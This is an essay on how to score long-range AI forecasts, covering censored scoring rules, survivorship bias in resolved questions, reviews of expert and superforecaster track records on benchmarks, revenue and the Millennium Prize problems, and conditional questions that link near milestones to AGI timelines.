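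The bias can be large in the version of the Brier score that gives extra weight to patients who remain under observation, to make up for those who have dropped out. Suppose the true chance of no event by some date is 60%, the chance of still being under observation then is 80%, and 10% of cases have neither an event nor a recorded end. Under the formula that Zobolas and colleagues derive, the report that scores best is 54%. A forecaster who believed the event had a 40% chance of happening by that date would therefore score better by reporting 46%.

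In the researchers' simulations, the log score never gave a wrong distribution a significantly better average than the true one, across 10,000 runs at each of several sample sizes. The Brier score at a single late date did so in 12% of runs with ten patients per sample. With observation cut off at a fixed time, it still did so in 6% of runs with 10,000 patients.

AI forecasts are simpler to score than patient records if a grader scores every forecast of a milestone on the same announced day, because each open forecast is then tracked until that day and none drops out early. The ordinary Brier score then needs no adjustment for deadlines that have passed. The problem of missing cases returns when a grader pools many questions, some of which a platform abandoned without scoring.

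The small number of cases is a harder limit. Zobolas and colleagues advise having at least 50 to 100 cases for a reliable comparison, but AGI will provide only one.

### What no score can test yet

Suppose A has a colleague who also gives 30% to the first period and 10% to the second, but puts the remaining 60% on 2031 to 2040 and nothing on "not by 2040". When 2030 ends without the milestone, both score −0.51, even though A thinks it will probably not come by 2040 and the colleague is certain that it will.

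Jonkers and colleagues prove that this holds for every scoring rule. If two distributions agree up to the last date of observation, they predict the same observable data, so no score based on those data can distinguish them. Their example is a study that follows patients for two years but reports a five-year risk. The figure for years three to five depends on an assumption about how the curve continues. So do the mean waiting time and any quantile beyond the period observed.

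This limits what anyone can say about long AI timelines. The LEAP experts' median answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039 and an 80% chance before 2100. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2039, that forecast will have a log score of ln 0.80, or −0.22. A sceptic who matched the experts' probabilities up to that date but gave AGI no chance afterwards would have the same score, so thirteen years of observation would not show whether 80% or the sceptic's 20% was the better forecast for AGI before 2100.

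A grader also can't test B's median by the end of 2030, because it falls in 2034. By then the grader can test B's 5% for the end of 2027, B's 25% for the end of 2030, and the part of the curve between those dates. Anyone who publishes a score for an open forecast should therefore state the last date the score covers. Until the horizon, evidence about the later part of the curve has to come from outside the score, for example from the forecaster's reasons or related milestones that settle sooner.

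### Telling "late" from "never"

Cure models can use data from many cases to estimate the probability that an event never happens. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues state that this requires observation to continue until after everyone who will ever have the event has had it.

Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, note that a short study often overstates the cured share because patients whose events come later are counted as cured. In their tutorial, Mudunkotuwa and colleagues fit a curve to data from a leukaemia trial and estimate that 32% of patients were cured. The curve also implies that 28% of the uncured patients had not yet had an event after one year, so 51% of all patients were event-free at that point. Counting them all as cured would have overstated the cured share by 19 percentage points. After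 7.3 years only 0.2% of the uncured remained event-free, so the error would have been close to zero.

Silva-Resende and colleagues turn this into a planning tool. The researcher chooses what share of the eventual events may still be outstanding, and the fitted curve gives the time needed. For the curve in the leukaemia trial, a shape of 0.80 and a scale of 0.75 years, the time until a share a remains is

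0.75 × (−ln a)^(1/0.80) years,

or about 2.9 years for 5% and 5.0 years for 1%. Working this out requires knowing how late the latecomers can be, which is what a short study can't reveal. A flat stretch in the curve is not proof either. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging by eye can lead researchers to overestimate the cured share, and considers it unrealistic to expect a date after which an event is impossible. The practical standard is that later events have become very unlikely.

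Meeting that standard for AGI would take most of the century. If we interpolate linearly between the LEAP experts' published dates, which are conditional on AGI arriving, 5% of the probability of arrival still lies after about 2093. If AGI had not arrived by then, someone who held the experts' views should still give it a 17% chance of arriving before 2100. This calculation also relies on the experts' own timing, which nobody could have checked without an arrival to compare it with.

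A large set of narrower milestones, such as a list of open mathematical problems, is more like a group of patients. A researcher could plot the share that AI has not yet solved and see whether it levels off. But one patient's relapse doesn't usually cause another's, whereas a single new method could solve dozens of problems at once. The curve might stay flat for years until researchers find that method and then drop within months, so a plateau would be much weaker evidence that AI will never solve the remaining problems than a plateau in a clinical trial is that the remaining patients will never relapse.

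## What the resolved AI forecasts show

A platform's list of settled questions is a misleading source for a track record on AI milestones with distant deadlines, because a "by date D" question can settle before D only as "yes".

Suppose a platform opens 100 unrelated questions, each on whether AI will reach some milestone within ten years. Every milestone has a 5% chance of arriving in each year if it hasn't already arrived, so the correct forecast for each question is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. After three years, about 14 questions have resolved, all as "yes", and 86 are still open. On those 14 alone, a forecaster who said 40% for every question has an average Brier score of 0.36, while one who said 80% has 0.04 (lower is better). Once all 100 questions have resolved, about 40 of them as "yes", the first forecaster's score is 0.24 and the second's is 0.40.

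### Which forecasts to count

A grader can avoid this bias by selecting questions based on their scheduled deadline. A record of questions due by the end of 2026 would include all of them, whether they settled in 2024 or on the last day. The drawback is that none of the 100 questions above could enter the record for ten years.

The other remedy is to score "not yet" as an outcome. With a constant hazard, a 40% chance over ten years implies 14% over the first three, and the enthusiast's 80% implies 38%. Scoring all 100 milestones after three years gives the first forecaster 0.12 and the enthusiast 0.18, which ranks them correctly seven years before the ten-year period ends. The grader needs each forecaster's probability for the three-year mark. If nobody asked for it, the grader has to assume how the probability grows over time.

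Forecasts of a record, such as the highest score any AI has achieved on a benchmark, have the same bias. A record can only rise, so if it passes someone's forecast for 2030 in 2026, that forecast is already known to be too low. A forecast that is too high can't be proven wrong until 2030. A review of open forecasts will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates, even if forecasters err equally often in both directions.

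Researchers who test language models as forecasters have the same problem. Waiting for events is slow, so they usually ask a model about the recent past and try to withhold later information. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because a no couldn't be graded until 2040. One set of questions that settled between June 2023 and January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of that set, and at least 10% of another, had settled before their deadlines.

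Those shares are large enough to affect comparisons between forecasters. If the honest forecast for such a question is 40% and a model guesses 100%, its average Brier score improves by 0.014 on the first set and 0.036 on the second. Superforecasters led the best language models by only 0.017 (0.086 against 0.103). Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which testers could already have checked every possible answer. They also warn against writing test questions from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. On one set made that way, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

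### Two reviews from 2023

Levermore (2023) scored 32 narrow milestones from AI Impacts' 2016 survey of AI researchers, such as folding laundry and transcribing speech as well as a person can. He checked all 32 on one date, including those AI had not reached, so his sample doesn't have the early-"yes" bias. He estimated that the researchers had expected AI to reach about 9 milestones by then, and judged that it had reached 10, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21. It would have worsened to about 0.27 if every predicted wait had been 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if every wait had been shortened by the same factor.

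The researchers were therefore about right on the overall pace but less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Their median answers gave AI an even chance of winning at the game Angry Birds within four years and of writing good Python code within ten. Levermore judged in 2023 that AI could write the code but not win the game, and that progress had generally been faster than expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics. Giving each of the 32 milestones a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, though nobody in 2016 could have known that 31% was the right figure. The researchers did have some idea of the order, because shuffling their forecasts among the milestones gives a worse average score of about 0.27.

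Levermore worried that his method was unfair to the forecasters because it rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the survey had asked about. A task with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten counted as 10% for the years in between. Drawing straight lines between the published points instead gives 0.22, so the rounding made almost no difference. His own judgements of what AI could do are a bigger source of doubt than the rounding.

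Metaculus reviewed the AI questions that had settled on its site by 2023. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community's Brier score was 0.207, and a forecast that gave more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. Metaculus published the review partly to rebut a claim that its AI forecasts were close to chance, and it compared these scores with the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%, which is easy to beat. How good 0.207 is depends on the share of questions that settled as "yes". If that share was 29%, a constant forecast of 29% would have scored 0.206, about the same as the community. Metaculus also simulated a perfectly calibrated community on the same questions and found that it would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

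The community did better on 88 questions about a number or a date. Its CRPS averaged 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the range, and a simulation suggested that luck was unlikely to explain the gap. Since the review included only questions that had resolved, any with a distant deadline could have been included only if the event happened early. The averages also don't separate errors about whether an event would happen from errors about when.

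### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of its questions had settled by mid-2025, out of 172. Four of them concerned AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

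| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Most forecasters underestimated how high the models would score on the three benchmarks. For the Olympiad, the error was about timing. The tournament asked for the year in which an AI would first win gold, so a forecaster who gave a 2.3% chance to 2025 or earlier may still have been nearly certain that an AI would eventually win.

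The Olympiad question also counts as settled only because an AI had reached gold level. Without it, the averages rise to 12.2% and 30%, so both groups of forecasters still underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more.

The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups did worse than a simple extrapolation of current trends, partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

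### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The AI Digest survey, with its 421 respondents, is the cleanest test in this record, because every question had the same deadline, 31 December 2025. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and the respondents were not typical. Half of them expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

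| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
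| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These are all forecasts of quantities. Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. Binksmith and colleagues note that the starting figures for three benchmarks include results from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open, so some people saw older figures when they answered.

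The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave respondents a starting total that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting total, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. On that reading, the outdated figure accounts for roughly half of the error, measured as a ratio, and faster growth than the median forecast implied accounts for the rest.

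The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three questions resolved "yes". The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, but three questions about one company's ratings are very little evidence. Epoch AI reports that many respondents knew models were improving but doubted that these models could give real help to people without expertise. Some thought OpenAI had reasons not to report a higher rating.

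### LEAP's panel and Todd's review

LEAP's experts are a more conventional group, and they underestimated AI benchmarks far more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that their median forecast was a score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. Of the experts, 23% had a median of 90% or more, while the public's median was 50%. Todd puts the record score at 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had joined the panel, thought he was more optimistic than most, and forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

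The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems, proved too low even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December.

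A commenter on that post pointed out that the 33% was five problems out of fifteen. Luck can noticeably change a score on so few problems, especially when the question is about the best score by any model. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average has about a 5% chance of solving five or more of fifteen, but with ten such models, the chance that at least one does so is about 39%. The 53% that Todd reports for the end of 2025 is much harder to explain as luck. If it also came from fifteen problems, it would mean eight correct answers, which a model with the same 14% average would achieve less than once in a thousand attempts.

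Forecasts of AI revenue were also too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. By the spring, METR's time horizon had already exceeded the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026. But Todd and most others expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none. Todd's own revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026, may prove too high.

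Todd wrote in October 2026, when many of these forecasts had weeks or years to run. His review could therefore include forecasts that had already proved too low, but not those that would turn out too high once their dates passed. This can't explain misses as large as those on FrontierMath, but it does mean that "almost everyone underestimated AI" shouldn't be read as a count over all forecasts. The AI Digest respondents' benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025, which have all come due, were too low about as often as they were right or too high.

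He gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he put his forecasts about halfway between the new trend and the old one, but progress stayed on the new one. Second, he misread low scores. Benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model at 4% is closer to the steep part than it looks.

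### Two Millennium Prize problems in one autumn

The largest errors concern research mathematics. In the 2016 survey that Levermore scored, the median researcher gave AI a 10% chance within ten years, and a 50% chance within fifty, of generating and proving theorems fit for top journals. VentureBeat reported that in the 2023 survey, the forecast fell to 22 years for publishable theorems and was 27 years for solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In the December 2024 survey, the median forecast for solving such a problem was about 2054.

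In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist in solving one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the answers of 277 experts. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and a quarter said 81% or more. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

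AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems within fifteen months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by one of the company's internal systems that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes him as saying he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's model. Both proofs have versions that the Lean proof checker can verify step by step.

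Even OpenAI's own researchers did not expect its model to solve the Navier-Stokes problem. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company set the model on all six open Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two. Up to 10,000 copies worked at once, for about 88 hours in all. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, one of the researchers.

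Whether the forecasters lose points for this depends on how each question is worded. LEAP's question settles as "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, credibly reports that a solution has been found. If humans found it with AI's help, a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible for humans alone. Without a report from Clay, the question settles as "no".

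The Clay institute's rules deliberately slow its decisions. They require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, as Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In the one earlier case, the Poincaré conjecture, Clay's decision came seven years after publication. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

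On that reading, the 2027 question will settle as "no" even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. For a "yes" by the end of 2030, a qualifying outlet must publish one of the proofs by the end of 2028, and mathematicians must accept it quickly. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of "enormous historic significance", but adds that human understanding of the proof is still to come and that an unhurried evaluation remains valuable.

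This statement could already count as a credible report from Clay that a solution has been found, since LEAP's criteria don't include the award of a prize. The Forecasting Research Institute will have to decide, and several hundred people's scores for 2027 depend on its decision.

Other questions about the same problems used other tests:

| Question | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
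| Will AI solve one before July 2025? | 1% | Settled as "no" |
| Will AI solve the next one to fall? | 38% in November 2025 | Points to "yes" |
| When will AI, working alone, solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal? | Median December 2035; 26.5% before 2030 | Waiting for a journal |
| LEAP: solved or substantially assisted by the end of 2027? | 10% | Very probably "no", unless Clay's statement counts |
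| LEAP: by the end of 2030? | 20% | Depends on how fast Clay acts |
| LEAP: by the end of 2040? | 60% | Probably "yes" |
| 2024 survey: when could AI solve such a problem? | Median about 2054 | Reached in September 2026 |

The first question in the table is clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, on Metaculus. Its forecasters get an excellent score for forecasting 1%, and would have got the same score if AI had needed another century. isinlor (2020) asked whether AI or people would solve the next problem, which removes most of the dependence on timing. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires AI to work alone. The Riemann proof might not qualify, since Alpöge worked on it with Claude, but the Navier–Stokes proof could.

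The milestone in the 2024 survey required no publication or prize, so the researchers' forecasts can't be defended on those grounds. If the hazard were constant, a median of 2054 would mean about a 4% chance of reaching the milestone by September 2026. The researchers were badly wrong about when it would happen, but the survey's median doesn't show how many of them were also wrong about whether it would.

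The two kinds of doubt are hard to separate in the LEAP forecasts. An expert who gave AI a 50% chance of solving a problem in time, and Clay a 40% chance of then confirming the solution by 2030, would have answered 20%. So would an expert who gave AI a 20% chance and thought Clay would act at once. In the written explanations that the Forecasting Research Institute summarises, many people with low forecasts cited the two-year rule, and many doubted that current models could produce the new ideas such a proof needs.

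The rule could also give Todd a good score for an estimate he calls "woefully off", 7% by December 2027. If that was his answer to LEAP's question and the question settles as "no", his Brier score will be 0.005, better than the median expert's. LEAP could have avoided this by asking two questions, one on whether a machine-checked proof exists by the deadline and one on whether Clay has accepted it.

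### Forecasts that were too fast

The heads of AI companies, by contrast, have mostly predicted milestones too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had graded five well-known predictions by September 2026 and found one correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had predicted in a bet that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The three predictions by company leaders all missed their deadline at the end of 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce.

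The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and its sample of five is tiny. Its grades also depend on what it measures. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training as radiologists. The site marks this wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows his advice was wrong, but it measures adoption, while his five-year forecast was about capability.

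Todd thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who took "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. His milder view is compatible with the website's, because a prediction that comes true four months after its deadline is wrong on a yes-or-no question but only slightly off on timing.

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize problem and would do so in a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. AI solved it after about twenty months, roughly two months after the latest date he gave, though OpenAI published the proof, not Google DeepMind. The Forecasting Research Institute found that LEAP panelists with high forecasts often cited his statement, while those with low forecasts tended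 to ignore or dismiss it. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. The Clay institute issued a statement about OpenAI's proof fifteen months later.

Many of the leaders' claims can't be graded because they have no deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, quotes Altman's remark that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars would appear "pretty soon". Other claims are still open, because Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders as expecting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of that period is still ahead.

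*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, but not by much. According to Todd, its authors put actual progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places two years after its start would come three to ten months late. Since their median dates were later than the scenario's, they should have expected progress to run somewhat behind it. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

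The State of AI Report marked three of its last ten predictions wrong, but its grades don't distinguish events that happen late from events that never happen. For example, its forecast about shopping by AI agents counts as a miss, though sales may pass the forecast's threshold in a later year.

### Late or wrong

To compare timing errors, a grader can divide the time a milestone took by the time the forecaster expected. A result of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, a result below 1 means it was too slow, and a result above 1 means it was too fast. This also works for median forecasts of the record score on a fixed date. If the median forecast for the end of 2030 is 75%, the forecaster sees an even chance of reaching 75% by then, so the end of 2030 is the median date for that score.

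| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro | 5 years | About a month | 0.02 |
| 2024 survey, AI solves a major open problem | 29 years | 21 months | 0.06 |
| LEAP experts, 75% on FrontierMath | 5.5 years | At most 15 months | At most 0.23 |
| Hassabis, a Millennium Prize problem | 12–18 months | 20 months | 1.1–1.7 |
| *AI 2027*, overall pace | | | 1.1–1.4 |
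| Company leaders, by Todd's rule | 6 months | 6–18 months | 1–3 |

By this measure the leaders' errors look small compared with those of the researchers and the panel. But the table has the same bias as a list of settled questions, because nobody can compute a ratio until the milestone arrives. It omits Musk's prediction and every other claim whose milestone hasn't arrived, and those have the highest ratios. A grader can give only a lower bound for them, which rises every year.

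None of the missed deadlines shows that a forecaster was wrong about whether a milestone will be reached. Musk's prediction may still come true, two years late or fifty. A few forecasts can be wrong regardless of what happens later, because they concern a quantity on a given date or the direction of a change. The AI Digest respondents' forecast of 2% for American public concern in 2025 was too high, and the number of radiologists rose in the years when Hinton's advice implied it would fall.

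### How many separate surprises

Most of the large underestimates share a cause, which makes them weaker evidence about who forecasts well. When models' reasoning improves faster, scores on MATH, FrontierMath, the Olympiad and hard programming problems rise together, and a proof of an open problem becomes more likely. Anyone who didn't foresee that improvement would have underestimated progress on all of them.

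The tournament's four AI outcomes show how much this matters. The experts gave them between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplied together, as if the outcomes were independent, those ratios favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If the outcomes had an average correlation of 0.5, the four would carry about as much information as

4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6

independent ones, and as a rough adjustment the odds would shrink to about 5 to 1. The 0.5 is a guess, and a higher correlation would shrink them further.

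Questions on other subjects therefore add more information than another mathematics benchmark would. Revenue is partly separate from model capability, since a company can have a better model and fail to sell it. Forecasters underestimated revenue too. They were about right to expect little change so far in employment and economic output. They overestimated public concern about technology and, in the tournament, hydrogen and carbon capture. Raising every estimate after the mathematics results would have made these overestimates worse.

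## Linking questions that settle soon to milestones that may be decades away

The resolved questions show who has forecast benchmarks, revenue and mathematics well so far, but most readers of AI timelines want to know whose forecast of AGI or transformative AI to trust. Graders can score a question that settles within two years, but the answer may be only weak evidence about whether transformative AI will ever arrive. "AGI by 2100?" addresses that directly, but nobody making plans today can wait for the score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the same dilemma for forecasts of existential catastrophe, where feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

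### The case for milestones six to 24 months away

Nobody can build a track record of forecasting AGI, because it will arrive at most once. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. Organisers would record who forecasts these well and give those people's forecasts more weight on questions about more distant milestones. The precedent is the US government tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, which identified forecasters and methods that clearly outperformed the rest.

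Questions that settle soon can also show which kinds of forecaster misjudge AI. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus community were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

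The plan needs many questions. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes around 100 to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one. Questions about AI alone may never provide that much evidence, because one advance can settle many of them. If the outcomes have an average correlation of 0.1, 100 questions provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that number above ten. The plan also assumes that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. Sarma and colleagues say that how to weight long-run forecasts by short-run records is an open problem.

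### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The organisers of the 2022 persuasion tournament set out to test whether accurate short-run forecasters share a view of the long run. So far they don't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations that were all close to zero, and none statistically significant, between accuracy on the 38 settled questions and estimates of various risks by 2100.

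If the analysis included all 169 participants, a correlation above about 0.15 would have been statistically significant, so it would probably have detected a strong link. It could have missed a moderate one, because luck in the accuracy scores weakens the measured correlation. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would shrink to 0.15. The 38 questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, so the scores partly measured skill on subjects other than AI.

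The tournament compared accuracy with estimates of risk, which are not forecasts of when AI will arrive. People can agree about how likely AGI is and disagree about its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.12%. Yet the two groups gave 88% and 90% for the arrival by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They differed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

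The AI Digest survey for 2025 offers a more direct test, because respondents said when they expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI found that those who expected such machines after 2030 did slightly better on the survey's questions than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference was not significant.

People who forecast earlier milestone dates tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who forecast later ones. The median forecast was too low on some benchmarks and too high on another, so higher forecasts probably scored better on some questions and worse on others. One year and about a dozen questions, several of which depend on the same advances, were very unlikely to show clearly which group forecast better.

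A longer record might not produce one either, because people who agree about benchmarks can disagree about what they imply. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland's median forecast for AGI was about 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. A major difference between them is how closely they think benchmark scores track progress towards AGI. If both correctly predict the same score, neither will see a reason to change his view of AGI.

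### Asking how a near milestone would change the forecast

A conditional question reveals that disagreement. Forecasters give one probability for the distant milestone if a nearer one is met, and another if it isn't.

The test of typical office work from the two definitions of "AGI 2027" requires AI to match the median professional on at least half of 500 tasks. Suppose Ada and Ben both give AI a 25% chance of passing by the end of 2028. They already agree on a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2040, so Ada's score would match Ben's on both questions, whatever the outcomes.

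Now ask both for the probability of AGI by 2040 if AI passes the test. Ben thinks current methods will either lead to AGI soon or never will, so a pass would be excellent news, and he says 88%. Ada expects a long road from office work to the best professionals, and says 46%. Their answers for a failure follow from the rule that the two branches must average out to the original forecast:

P(AGI) = P(pass) × P(AGI | pass) + P(fail) × P(AGI | fail).

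For Ben, 0.40 = 0.25 × 0.88 + 0.75 × x, so x is 24%. For Ada, x is 38%. Asking forecasters for both branches and checking the sum is worthwhile because people often give inconsistent answers. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of a pass, a 90% chance of AGI after a pass and a 40% chance of AGI overall has contradicted themselves, because the pass branch alone contributes 45%.

If AI passes the test, the result doesn't favor either forecaster, since both gave it a 25% chance. But their forecasts for 2040, which were identical, now differ by 42 percentage points. The gap shows that they disagree about the remaining steps, from office work to the work of the best professionals, so evidence about those steps could settle their dispute.

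### A question's expected information

An organiser with room for only a few questions needs to know which near milestones are worth asking about. The usual measure is how much a forecaster expects to learn about the distant milestone from the answer. Write b for the original probability of the distant milestone and a for the revised one. The size of the revision is

D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)],

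which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It equals the improvement in log score that the forecaster now expects from using a instead of b, if a is correct. The expected information is the average over the two answers:

P(pass) × D(P(AGI | pass), b) + P(fail) × D(P(AGI | fail), b).

For Ben, the office test is worth 0.25 × 0.501 + 0.75 × 0.057, or 0.168. Learning whether AGI will arrive by 2040 would be worth −0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.6 ln 0.6, or 0.673. The test therefore gives Ben 25% of the information he would get from knowing the answer, and gives Ada 0.4%.

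The measure is higher for questions about events that are reasonably likely and would change the forecast substantially. Suppose a forecaster would raise the probability of AGI by 2040 from 40% to 95% after some spectacular demonstration, but gives the demonstration only a 1% chance. Asking whether it will happen provides about 1% of the possible information, because it almost certainly won't happen, and its absence would barely change the forecast.

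Questions about AGI itself with early deadlines are often little more informative. Someone who shares the views of LEAP's median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, assuming a constant yearly chance until 2039, about a 7% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Learning whether AGI arrives by the end of 2030 would give this person only 3% of the possible information about whether it arrives before 2100. Learning whether it arrives by the end of 2039 would give them 10%. Ben, who expects AGI soon or never, would get 42% from the 2030 question.

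### Finding informative questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such questions. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to name events that would greatly change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, and each interview traced a path of increasingly strong warning signs, often at 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely selected events were and how each would change their forecast of extinction.

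Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The most informative question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, provided 6.3% of the possible information, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. A famous bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test provided 0.27%, and a question about machines matching human intelligence provided 0.14%.

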